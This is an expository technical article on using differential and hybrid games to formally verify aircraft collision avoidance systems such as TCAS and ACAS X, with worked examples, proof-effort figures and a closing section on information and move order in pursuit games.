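# Differential games as a model for verifying AI agents against an unpredictable opponent

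## Background on collision avoidance, games and neural controllers

A differential game is a mathematical model of a contest in which two players continuously influence the same changing situation. The players may be a pursuer and an evader, two aircraft, or a pilot and the wind. Engineers use such games to prove that a machine can stay safe in surroundings that nobody can predict. They set limits on what the second player, called the opponent, can do and look for a strategy that works against everything within those limits, so they don't need to forecast the opponent's behaviour. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a hybrid game, which combines separate decisions by the players with continuous motion. They proved that, within stated limits, one aircraft always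 has a manoeuvre that avoids the other. Neural networks are now candidates for collision avoidance too, and AI agents also face opponents, so the method is of interest well beyond aviation.

### Encounters between aircraft

An encounter involves an ownship, the aircraft that the guarantee protects, and an intruder, whose decisions the ownship does not control. The encounter counts as a failure if there is a near mid-air collision, which means that the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. This happens when the intruder enters a cylinder centered on the ownship, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet high, so an airliner that passes 1,000 feet directly overhead does not cause a failure.

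Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) point out in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that if two aircraft fly head-on at the same altitude and are already too close to manoeuvre, no flyable instruction can keep them apart. A safety guarantee must therefore specify the starting conditions under which it holds, which requires a precise description of the situation.

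The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. Take two aircraft flying level towards each other at the same altitude, 10,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. Those distances and speeds are the state. A differential equation gives the rate at which the state changes. In the model that Jeannin and colleagues used there are three of them:

r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a

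Here r is the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder, and a their relative vertical acceleration. A prime means a rate of change. With a closing speed of 500 feet per second, the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 feet after 19 seconds, and by then the aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude.

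An action is something a player can choose to do, such as setting the vertical acceleration. Suppose the ownship's pilot decides to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the usual assumption for such manoeuvres. The aircraft reaches that climb rate after about 3 seconds and has gained 100 feet after about 5.5 seconds. Even a pilot who takes 5 seconds to react has time to spare. If the aircraft had started 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the gap would have closed to 500 feet in 5 seconds, too soon for the climb to work even with an instant reaction.

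This arithmetic applies to an intruder that keeps flying level. If the intruder climbs in the same way at the same moment, v and h stay at zero and the two aircraft meet at a higher altitude.

A policy is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions, such as "descend if the intruder is above, otherwise climb". This policy can fail because two aircraft at the same altitude that both follow it will both climb. A strategy is broader, because its choice of action may also depend on what has happened so far, as in "climb, but reverse if the intruder starts climbing too". A winning strategy keeps the player safe whatever the opponent does within its limits. Reversing is not necessarily a winning strategy, since the intruder may reverse as well.

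### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for these situations. It was developed after a series of accidents, and a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, led the US Congress to make it compulsory on some aircraft. The *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, puts the number of equipped aircraft at 25,000 or more. TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left until the closest approach. Time is a better trigger than distance because a crew has much less time to react to a fast military jet five miles away than to a light aircraft at the same distance.

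When the risk is moderate, the crew receives a traffic advisory, which helps them spot the other aircraft. When the risk is serious, they receive a resolution advisory, which prescribes a range of vertical speeds, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". TCAS gives no instructions to turn. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. This removes the problem of two identical policies, but only if both crews obey.

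On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were approaching each other at right angles, at the same altitude, near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision avoidance system TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The air traffic controller, unaware of either advisory, told the Tupolev crew to descend. They followed the controller instead of TCAS, while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the German investigators gave two immediate causes: air traffic control had noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew had followed its instruction.

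Neither crew was an adversary, but the Boeing crew's descent was the right response only if the intruder climbed or held its altitude. The version of TCAS on board, 7.0, could reverse an advisory that was no longer working, but according to EUROCONTROL it failed to do so when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other, as happens when both descend side by side. Eight more such events came to light in European airspace over the following five years. Version 7.1 corrected the logic, allowing a reversal only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain before the closest approach.

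Cleaveland and colleagues conclude from such cases that pilots who share the aim of avoiding a collision can still make decisions that interfere with each other, because they see different things and decide independently. Treating the intruder as an opponent covers confusion and misunderstanding as well as malice. It also covers many manoeuvres that no sane pilot would fly, so requiring safety against all of them may call for earlier or sharper avoidance than most real encounters need.

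### ACAS X and its table of scores

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. By 2026, US and European regulators had both acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, FlightGlobal reported. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, had also recommended requiring it on newly built aircraft, but the FAA had not yet committed to this, according to The Air Current.

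TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X chooses its advisories using a large table of scores computed in advance. For each state of an encounter, the table holds a score for every possible advisory, including "clear of conflict", which means the crew doesn't need to act. About once a second, the system estimates the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries, adjusts the result for factors such as proximity to the ground, and issues the advisory with the best score.

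The real table is hard to study from outside, so researchers often use simplified versions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents one called VerticalCAS. Its state has five variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until horizontal separation is lost, and the previous advisory. Dividing these into discrete values gives about 36 million states.

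The next component is a probabilistic model of what happens in the next second. VerticalCAS gives the intruder three possible vertical accelerations, a middle value with probability one half and two extremes with probability one quarter each, and treats the ownship's response to an advisory in the same way. Because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, adding rewards to this model makes it a Markov decision process. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, and an advisory carries a small one because needless alarms disturb crews and wear down their trust.

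A computer then fills in the scores by dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of a decision from the values of the decisions that can follow it. It applies this rule to every state and action, again and again, until the numbers settle:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The score Q of action a in state s is the immediate reward R plus γ times the average of the best scores available in the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities T. The factor γ is usually a little below one, which makes the sum of rewards over time converge. The finished policy picks the highest-scoring action in each state.

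An example with invented numbers illustrates this policy. Suppose a near mid-air collision scores −10,000, an advisory scores −10, and the advisory would certainly prevent the collision. If silence leads to a collision with probability 1 in 100, its expected score is −100, so the advisory is better. If the probability is 1 in 2,000, the expected score of silence is −5, so the best policy is to stay silent and accept the risk. This is a sensible trade for a system that has to work every day in crowded airspace, but it deliberately leaves some collisions possible.

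### Neural networks in place of the table

Such tables grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers originally turned to neural networks because a network can learn to approximate the scores using far less memory.

The networks are ReLU networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies the function relu(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, two units can compute the size of the altitude gap between two aircraft from their relative altitude h, because relu(h) + relu(−h) = |h|, whichever aircraft is higher. The graph of |h| is a line with one bend. Larger networks combine many such bent lines into complicated surfaces, and training adjusts the weights until the surface lies close to the scores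 in the table.

Julian and Kochenderfer replaced the VerticalCAS table with nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, and cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. This roughly 12,000-fold reduction overstates the saving, because the networks cover only intruders in level flight, whereas the table covers 39 vertical speeds of the intruder. For level flight alone, the reduction is still large, but closer to 300-fold.

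The networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer trained them to keep this agreement high by penalising errors that might change the top-ranked advisory at least 40 times as heavily as harmless ones. A tiny error can still swap two advisories that have nearly equal scores. The percentage does not show whether a swap matters, because that depends on where the aircraft go next. Some compressed networks do give unsafe advice.

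### Three kinds of safety claim

People can mean different things when they call a collision avoidance system safe. The weakest meaning is that no near mid-air collision occurred in simulation. Developers of ACAS X rely heavily on this kind of evidence, and run the system through large numbers of artificial but realistic encounters. But they can run only finitely many, so they can miss rare faults. If a fault causes a collision in one encounter out of a million, a million independent simulations still have a 37% chance of missing it.

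A probabilistic claim puts an upper bound on the chance of a collision under an assumed distribution of encounters and manoeuvres. The bound is reliable only if that distribution is realistic. In VerticalCAS, the intruder's acceleration is drawn at random each second, and the strongest upward value has a probability of one quarter. Ten seconds of acceleration at that value therefore has a probability of about one in a million in the model. Yet it would take an intruder from level flight to a climb of about 2,400 feet per minute, which is not unusual for an airliner. The table does respond as the climb develops, because the intruder's vertical speed is part of the state, but the calculation behind its scores gave almost no weight to such sustained acceleration.

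A worst-case claim is that no permitted behaviour of the opponent causes a collision, and it involves no probabilities. For an aircraft game, it has the form "there is a strategy for the ownship such that, for every intruder behaviour within the limits and at every moment, the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically". The claim depends on the limits chosen, just as a probabilistic claim depends on the distribution assumed. Cleaveland and colleagues cap the intruder's vertical acceleration because, they explain, the ownship cannot always escape a strictly more manoeuvrable intruder, so the claim could not be proved without such a limit.

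A system can do well by the probabilistic standard and still fail the worst-case one. Jeannin and colleagues compared an ACAS X table, built to make collisions improbable, with advisories they could prove safe for every way a pilot might comply. They assumed the intruder flew in a straight line and checked all of the table's almost 649 billion grid points. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the table's advisory was either provably safe or impossible to improve on at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

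In one of these cases, which assumed an immediate response, the ownship was about to pass safely through the intruder's altitude. The advisory "do not climb" made it level off on a collision course, leading to a near mid-air collision about 20 seconds later. The cause was largely a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the designers then began improving. Many of the other cases are less serious than they appear, because the proof treated each advisory as final, whereas ACAS X would often have issued a correction in time.

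A worst-case claim also depends on the players, including the ownship, behaving as the model requires. Jeannin and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and a pilot who complies within a few seconds. But according to FAA figures cited by The Air Current, only 65% of pilots comply with advisories to climb and 70% with advisories to descend.

A neural network that flew the aircraft itself would remove some of these human delays. However, the aircraft proof establishes only that a winning strategy exists, and ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will learn one. The proof also assumes known dynamics, a bounded opponent, accurate measurement and timely reactions. Whether similar worst-case claims can be made about learned policies, and then about AI agents whose surroundings may have no agreed equations, depends on how far these assumptions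 still hold.

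## The proof that an ownship strategy exists against every permitted intruder

Cleaveland and colleagues built on a proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) about an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Such an intruder makes no decisions, so the only question is whether the ownship's advisory will work. Cleaveland and colleagues kept the geometry of that proof but let the intruder climb and descend.

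### The safe region when the intruder flies straight

The ACAS X table divides its state space into about 29 million interpolation regions, which is too many to verify directly. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out, for each advisory, the states from which a pilot who follows it can never have a near mid-air collision. These states form the advisory's safe region, which the team could compare with any version of the table.

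They described an advisory by a direction w and a target vertical speed v_lo. "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" has w = +1 and v_lo = 1,500, while "do not climb" has w = −1 and v_lo = 0. To comply, the pilot accelerates in the direction w at a rate of at least a_lo until the vertical speed reaches the target, and then keeps it at the target or beyond. For most advisories a_lo is g/4, or about 8 feet per second squared.

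Infinitely many flight paths comply with a given advisory. For an advisory to climb, the lowest of them accelerates at exactly a_lo and stops accelerating at exactly v_lo. If the ownship starts with a relative climb rate v, the height it has gained on the intruder after t seconds along this path is

h_n(t) = v·t + ½·a_lo·t² while t < (v_lo − v)/a_lo

h_n(t) = v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/(2·a_lo) from then on

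The first line describes a parabola and the second a straight climb. The term subtracted in the second line is the extra height the ownship would have gained by climbing at v_lo from the start.

Every other compliant path lies on or above this one. So if the lowest path is more than 100 feet above the intruder at some moment, a pilot who complies more vigorously is also at least that far above it. One curve therefore stands in for all the others, and the safe region of a climb advisory is the set of states in which

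for every t ≥ 0: |r − r_v·t| > 500 or h_n(t) − h > 100

where r and h are the values at the start. Descend advisories have a mirror-image condition.

Take two aircraft at the same altitude, with no relative climb, closing at 800 feet per second. The advisory is again to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The ownship gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it spends accelerating and the other 61 in a steady climb, so it needs about 5.55 seconds in all. The aircraft close by about 4,440 feet in that time and must still be more than 500 feet apart at the end of it. The advisory is therefore safe only if the encounter begins more than about 4,940 feet apart. For encounters like this one, the condition reduces to a single inequality:

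r > 500 + (r_v/v_lo)·(100 + v_lo²/(2·a_lo))

A stronger advisory, with a target of 2,500 feet per minute, reduces the minimum distance slightly, to about 4,490 feet. The ownship is still accelerating when it passes 100 feet, after 4.98 seconds, so a higher target would not reduce the distance further, and no advisory passes the test from closer in.

That doesn't mean a collision is inevitable from 4,400 feet. A pilot who pulled up at g/2 would escape even from 3,400 feet, but the advisory only requires g/4. Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, not that they are necessary. They also give a case in which an advisory to climb fails the test, although only an infinite acceleration could cause a near mid-air collision. In that case, the intruder is more than 100 feet above the ownship, exactly 500 feet away horizontally, and moving away.

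The aircraft in the example fly head-on, but the result also covers straight paths that cross at an angle. If the aircraft would miss each other horizontally by n feet, Jeannin and colleagues showed that the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one in which the radius to avoid is √(500² − n²) feet instead of 500. With a miss distance of 300 feet, for instance, the radius is 400 feet.

The proof extends the guarantee to unlimited time by using the safe region as an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. If the aircraft in the example start 5,000 feet apart, then after 2 seconds of minimal compliance they are 3,400 feet apart, and the ownship is 16 feet higher and climbing at 16 feet per second. The lowest compliant path from this new state is the remainder of the original path, so the condition still holds. Climbing harder adds to the margin. The condition also covers t =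 0, so the aircraft are not too close at any moment when it holds. If every new advisory must also pass the test before the system issues it, the argument holds for any number of advisories.

### Reading a formula of differential game logic

Once the intruder can manoeuvre, the ownship's future no longer depends only on the advisory and how the pilot follows it. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore restated the problem in differential game logic, a formal language that Platzer (2014), in *Differential Game Logic*, developed for proving which player can win a hybrid game. A formula contains a short program, which sets out the rules of the game, and a condition for winning. The program uses these operators:

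| Notation | What happens |
|---|---|
| x := 5 | x takes the value 5 |
| x := ∗ | the player in control gives x any value |
| ?Q | the player in control loses at once unless Q is true |
| α ∪ β | the player in control chooses between games α and β |
| α; β | the players play α and then β |
| α∗ | the player in control decides after each round of α whether to play another |
| {x′ = f(x)} | x follows the differential equation for as long as the player in control wants |
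| α^d | the players swap control throughout α |

The players are traditionally called Angel and Demon. Angel is in control unless the duality operator, written as a small d, switches control to Demon. The formula [α]φ means that Demon has a strategy that makes φ true at the end of game α, whatever Angel does. The names have no moral significance, and in the aircraft proof the ownship plays Demon and the intruder plays Angel.

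A game with a single move illustrates the operator. The formula

[x := 1 ∪ x := −1] x > 0

is false, because the opponent will choose −1. The formula

[(x := 1 ∪ x := −1)^d] x > 0

is true, because the choice now belongs to the ownship, which will choose 1. Platzer compares the duality operator to turning a chessboard round so that the players change sides. Tests change sides as well. A test inside the d binds the ownship, and a test outside it binds the opponent.

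For an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, the formula has this form:

start → [( advisory; (a_o := ∗; ?(−a_max ≤ a_o ≤ a_max))^d; ( a_i := ∗; ?(−c < a_i < c); {r′ = −r_v, h′ = −v, v′ = a_o − a_i} )∗ )∗] (|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100)

The arrow means "if … then" and the symbol ∨ means "or". At the start, the state must lie in the safe region of some advisory. Each round begins with either the current advisory or a new one that passes the safe-region test. The ownship then chooses its vertical acceleration a_o, up to a_max in either direction. The intruder chooses its acceleration a_i, within the limit c, and the aircraft move. The inner loop lets the intruder change its acceleration any number of times before the ownship's next turn.

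The winning condition applies only to the end of the game, but the proof guarantees safety at every moment because the opponent controls the loops and the duration of each stretch of motion. If the aircraft were ever too close, the opponent could stop the game at that instant and win. The opponent also picks the advisory, so the proof must cover every advisory that passes the test.

This theorem is weaker than the older one in one respect. Jeannin and colleagues proved that an advisory is safe however the pilot complies with it. In the game, the d around the ownship's choice means that the ownship needs only one safe acceleration. Cleaveland and colleagues note that without the d the formula would have to hold for every possible acceleration, including those of a pilot who isn't paying attention, and would be false.

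Strictly speaking, this is a hybrid game, because the players act between stretches of continuous motion. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) distinguishes this from a differential game, in which the players can act during the motion. The difference matters little for the intruder here, which can make each stretch as short as it likes.

Platzer proved that in every state of a hybrid game exactly one player has a winning strategy. A proof of the aircraft formula certifies that the ownship has one from the given starting states. Failing to find a proof does not show which player has one. The logic also treats the players' goals as exact opposites, although both pilots want to avoid a collision. In *Three-player Differential Game Logic*, Butte (2026) argues that this assumption gives overly conservative results when players share a safety goal, and extends the logic to three players who may form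 coalitions. With only two aircraft, however, the only possible coalition is full cooperation between them, which did not happen in the Überlingen collision.

### The strategy against an intruder that climbs or descends

ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The ownship must therefore choose an acceleration that works for every acceleration a_i the intruder might pick, and it may have to keep that choice while the intruder changes a_i several times.

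The relative climb rate changes at the rate a_o − a_i. To reproduce the lowest compliant path from the older proof, or do better, the ownship needs this difference to be at least a_lo. Since a_i is always below c, an acceleration of a_lo + c is enough. Once the relative climb rate has reached v_lo, the ownship only has to stop it from falling again, and for that an acceleration of c is enough. For an advisory to climb, the winning strategy is therefore

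a_o = a_lo + c while v < v_lo

a_o = c once v ≥ v_lo

and for an advisory to descend, the same accelerations point downwards. The ownship can fly this only if a_max ≥ a_lo + c, so it must be able to out-accelerate the intruder by at least a_lo. The theorem does not cover an encounter between two identical aircraft that both use their full acceleration.

With this strategy, Cleaveland and colleagues can reuse the old safe region unchanged, because the region depends only on relative height and relative climb rate, and these develop at least as favourably as they did against an intruder in straight flight. The region again serves as the invariant of the outer loop. For the phase in which the ownship accelerates at c, the proof also needs an invariant for the inner loop, which is that the relative climb rate never drops below v_lo.

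Suppose the intruder in the example can accelerate vertically at up to c = g/8. The ownship must then be able to accelerate at 3g/8. If the intruder climbs as hard as it can, the ownship's advantage is 3g/8 − g/8 = g/4, as before. The relative climb rate reaches 25 feet per second after 3.1 seconds, and the ownship is 100 feet above the intruder after 5.55 seconds. The minimum starting distance is still about 4,940 feet. An ownship that accelerated at only g/4 would be just 62 feet above the intruder after 5.55 seconds, and a near mid-air collision would follow.

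The ownship gets clear sooner when the intruder is less hostile. Under the same rule, it reaches 100 feet of separation in about 4.5 seconds if the intruder stays level and about 3.9 seconds if the intruder descends at g/8. A separate model, which has more conditions to check, lets the intruder partly control the closing speed instead of its altitude.

### Advisories that are safe only for a while

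So far an advisory has counted as safe only if the ownship could follow it forever. The designers of ACAS X found this too restrictive when Jeannin and colleagues showed them early results. A system limited to such advisories would have to issue strong ones early and often, many of them needlessly. ACAS X usually begins with no advisory or a mild one, such as "do not descend", and issues a stronger one if the threat grows.

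An obvious relaxation is to require safety only for a limited time ε, after which the system must choose again. Cleaveland and colleagues proved a version of this, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that a safe advisory will exist when ε runs out. For example, the two aircraft could again be at equal altitude and closing at 800 feet per second, but only 4,000 feet apart. The advisory is "do not descend" and ε is 4 seconds. If the ownship stays level, the aircraft are still 800 feet apart after 4 seconds, so the advisory passes the test. But no safe advisory exists at that point, because the aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.4 seconds.

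In the game, the opponent must choose an advisory that passes the test. If no advisory passes, the opponent has no legal move and loses, so the ownship wins the game one second before the aircraft meet. The claim that every continuation of the game is safe is then vacuously true, because there are no continuations. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the bounded-time theorem as meaningful only for the first ε seconds and use it as a building block.

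To repair it, they adopted an idea from Jeannin and colleagues, who call an advisory safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Under the new test, an advisory must prevent a near mid-air collision for ε seconds, and another advisory must then exist that is safe forever. In the example, the aircraft close by 3,200 feet during the 4 seconds of level flight and must then be at least 4,940 feet apart for "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" to work. "Do not descend" is therefore safeable from about 8,140 feet, or from about 7,690 feet if the follow-up is the strongest climb advisory, so the start at 4,000 feet fails the test.

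The follow-up may also be a reversal from climbing to descending. The worst case is then an ownship that has responded too vigorously to the first advisory and is now high and climbing fast. The model therefore also needs an upper limit on the first manoeuvre, typically an acceleration a_up of g/2 and a climb rate v_up of 10,000 feet per minute. An advisory to climb passes if the ownship could still avoid the intruder by climbing harder from the lowest path it might have flown, or by descending from the highest.

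When the intruder can manoeuvre, the ownship needs a wider gap between a_lo and a_up to keep the relative acceleration within those bounds. Its own acceleration must stay between a_lo + c and a_up − c, so the theorem requires a_up > a_lo + 2c. With the usual values of g/4 and g/2, c must be less than g/8, and the intruder in the worked example narrowly fails this condition. Raising a_up would admit that intruder, but a reversal would then have to account for a wider range of paths. The strategy also relies on an immediate signal when the relative climb rate is about to leave its permitted range.

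Jeannin and colleagues said informally, but did not prove, that a system restricted to safeable advisories would always find a next one. Cleaveland and colleagues use their invariant to prove that a safe follow-up exists. The invariant holds at the start of every round and includes the second part of the test.

The change greatly reduced the count of faulty states in ACAS X, which was about 15 billion when advisories had to be safe forever. Under the safeable test, Jeannin and colleagues found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. These errors are more worrying because later advisories may not be able to correct them.

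In one such state, the aircraft were 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart in altitude, closing at only 90 feet per second, and both were descending. The table's advisory was for the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. Increasing the descent to 2,500 feet per minute, the strongest descend advisory, would not have been enough to clear the intruder, but a climb would have worked.

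### Proof effort and automation

Cleaveland and colleagues wrote their proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if it can check every step. The user guides it with a script of commands called tactics. The size of the script roughly indicates the human effort, and the checking time reflects how hard the arithmetic is.

| Intruder | Requirement on the advisory | Tactic steps | Checking time (seconds) |
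|---|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | Safe forever | 163 | 18 |
| Manoeuvres vertically | Safe forever | 196 | 35 |
| Manoeuvres horizontally | Safe forever | 242 | 35 |
| Straight flight | Safe for a limited time | 540 | 112 |
| Manoeuvres vertically | Safe for a limited time | 724 | 319 |
| Straight flight | Safeable | 3,402 | 1,786 |
| Manoeuvres vertically | Safeable | 2,782 | 1,404 |

Moving to safeable advisories took far more work than letting the intruder manoeuvre. The last proof is shorter than the one above it only because the team had learned from the earlier attempt how to organise the cases.

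The logic reduces each theorem to statements about real numbers. An algorithm can decide these in principle, but its running time grows so quickly with the number of variables that people have to simplify the statements first. Cleaveland and colleagues separated climbing from descending, discarded irrelevant assumptions, and supplied the accelerations from the winning strategy so that the algorithm didn't have to search for them. Even so, arithmetic took 1,163 of the 1,404 seconds in the last proof.

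Finding the strategy and the invariant takes an expert much more effort than running half an hour of computing, and language models have begun to take over some of that work. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, write tactics for KeYmaera X. After each failure, the model summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. It proved all five of the team's test problems, none of which KeYmaera X could prove with its built-in automation. Without the summaries, it proved only two.

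One of the five is a game about wildlife. A forest department must keep predator and prey populations above a minimum, and it can add animals of both kinds at intervals whose length the opponent chooses. In GPT-5's proof, the department tops up both populations to the level where births and deaths balance. The populations then stay constant, so the length of the wait doesn't matter. The invariant is that neither population is ever below its minimum or above its balance level. The script is 49 lines long. Another problem, about the cooling system of a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. Four parallel runs solved it in 47 minutes, and the model calls cost $6.90.

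KeYmaera X checks the result, so a bad suggestion from the language model wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem. Kabra and colleagues also had the system construct control envelopes, which list every action proved safe in each state, and it succeeded on four of the five problems. None of the five involved aircraft, and people still had to write down the rules of each game. But if proofs become easy to produce, researchers can correct a model and prove its theorem again, and several features of the aircraft model need correcting.

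### Climb rates, delays and advisories in real flight

In the aircraft game, v is the relative climb rate. The model limits each aircraft's vertical acceleration but not its climb rate. The upper limit v_up in the later models also applies to the relative rate.

This is harmless in a fast encounter. If the intruder in the worked example climbs at g/8 throughout, the ownship is climbing at about 2,840 feet per minute when it gets 100 feet clear. Jeannin and colleagues give 5,000 feet per minute as the usual limit in encounters, and the ACAS X table goes up to 10,000.

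In a slow encounter, by contrast, two aircraft closing head-on at 10 feet per second stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for 100 seconds. If the intruder keeps accelerating upwards at g/8, the strategy has the ownship climbing at about 27,000 feet per minute by the end, which no airliner can do. If the ownship could climb at no more than 2,500 feet per minute, an intruder still free to accelerate at g/8 would catch up with it after about 21 seconds, even if the ownship reached that rate instantly. Switching to a descent wouldn't help, because the ownship would have to pass through the intruder's altitude. So the theorem is true of the model, but its conclusion can fail for an aircraft with a maximum climb rate.

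The intruder in this example is just as unrealistic, so a better model would limit both aircraft's climb rates. It might require the ownship's maximum to exceed the intruder's by the advised relative rate. But that would again rule out two aircraft of the same type, and the theorem would need a new proof.

In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) had already limited the vertical speed and acceleration of each aircraft separately. They describe a flight as a sequence of manoeuvres, each with its own duration and range of permitted speeds, and calculate the highest and lowest altitudes each aircraft could reach. The encounter is safe if the two altitude ranges stay more than 100 feet apart whenever the aircraft might be close horizontally. This method allows for turns and delayed reactions,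 but the user has to specify the sequence of manoeuvres for both aircraft in advance, whereas the game proof provides a strategy that can respond to what the intruder does.

Results from Kouskoulas and colleagues also suggest that slow encounters deserve particular attention. They checked 589,560 states in which both aircraft carried a prototype of ACAS X. In 3,301 of them, simulation of the full system ended in a near mid-air collision although safe advisories had been available. The closing speed in these cases was always between 10 and 200 feet per second. The developers were correcting the problem when the paper appeared.

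The game also assumes that the ownship begins to accelerate as soon as the advisory arrives. If the pilot in the worked example flew level for 5 seconds first, the minimum starting distance would grow by 4,000 feet, to about 8,940. The older proof by Jeannin and colleagues includes a delay and allows for the pilot doing the wrong thing during it. One of the combinations they tested is a delay of 3 seconds with accelerations of up to g/3. In the worst case, the ownship accelerates downwards for those 3 seconds and doesn't get 100 feet above the intruder until 17 seconds after the advisory. The minimum starting distance then rises to about 14,150 feet.

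Real advisories specify the ownship's climb rate, while those in the game specify its climb rate relative to the intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues convert between them using the intruder's vertical speed when the advisory is issued. If the intruder is flying level at that moment, "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" means the same thing in both until the intruder starts to climb. A pilot who accelerates at g/4 to 1,500 feet per minute and stays there has complied with the displayed advisory. But if the intruder climbs at g/8, that pilot is only 38 feet above it after 5.55 seconds, and a near mid-air collision follows unless ACAS X strengthens the advisory in time. To win the game, the pilot would have to accelerate at 3g/8 and keep increasing the climb rate beyond the displayed one.

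## Who moves first and what each player knows

In the aircraft game, the ownship chooses its acceleration first and keeps it, while the intruder can change its own any number of times. A different order of play might have produced a different theorem. Differential game theory explains when the order matters and offers a way to compute which states are safe instead of proving their safety by hand.

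The mathematician Rufus Isaacs began the theory of differential games in a 1951 report on games of pursuit for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. As Bernhard recounts in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (2015), few people noticed the work until Isaacs published a book in 1965. Isaacs distinguished games of kind, where the question is whether the pursuer can catch the evader, from games of degree, where the question is how long the capture takes. Collision avoidance is a game of kind, with the intruder as the pursuer.

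### Committing in advance and reacting

Suppose a drone must stay less than 1 metre from the centre line of a corridor. Its position x changes at the rate x′ = u + d, where the drone controls its own speed u and an opponent controls the wind speed d. Both can take any value from −1 to 1 metre per second, and the drone starts on the centre line.

If the drone has to fix its whole schedule of speeds in advance, it loses within a second. Suppose the schedule would carry it s metres to the right in that time. The opponent blows steadily to the right, and the drone ends up 1 + s metres off the line. If the schedule would carry it left, the opponent blows left. Game theorists call such a schedule an open-loop strategy.

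A drone that measures its position can fly at u = −x instead, so that it steers back harder the further it has drifted. Then x′ = −x + d, and even the strongest wind can only push the drone closer and closer to the 1-metre limit without reaching it. A control rule that uses only the current state is called state feedback.

Most controllers use state feedback, but it is awkward to build a theory on. Bernhard points out that the best feedback rules often switch abruptly, and then the differential equation may have no solution, or several. For example, suppose a drone in still air flies left at full speed when x ≥ 0 and right at full speed when x < 0. At x = 0 it must move left, but anywhere to the left of that line it must move right, so no path starting on the line obeys the rule.

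Several mathematicians, among them Roxin, Varaiya, Elliott and Kalton, got round this with the non-anticipative strategy. It is a rule δ that takes the other player's actions over time, u, and returns a response, δ[u]. It has to satisfy one condition:

if u₁ and u₂ agree up to time t, then δ[u₁] and δ[u₂] agree up to time t

The response can depend on all of the other player's past and current actions, but not on future ones.

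Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, compared non-anticipative strategies with the alternatives for checking safety. Open-loop strategies don't describe controllers that use feedback, and an opponent that could see future actions would be unrealistically strong. State feedback would be the natural model, but it is hard to express as an equation, so they gave the opponent a non-anticipative strategy, which includes all the information of state feedback plus the controller's current action. This extra information can only add to the states counted as unsafe, so it never causes an unsafe state to be counted as safe.

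The same treatment covers quantities that are merely uncertain, such as an aircraft's exact speed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it may be too pessimistic in such cases, because it allows a constant but unknown quantity to change from one instant to the next in whatever way does the most harm.

### When the order decides the outcome

How much the opponent gains from seeing the current action depends on the equations of motion. Let x start at 0 and change at the rate

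x′ = u·d

where the controller chooses u, the opponent chooses d, and each may pick only −1 or 1. The controller wants x to be positive. In effect, the opponent decides whether the steering works normally or in reverse.

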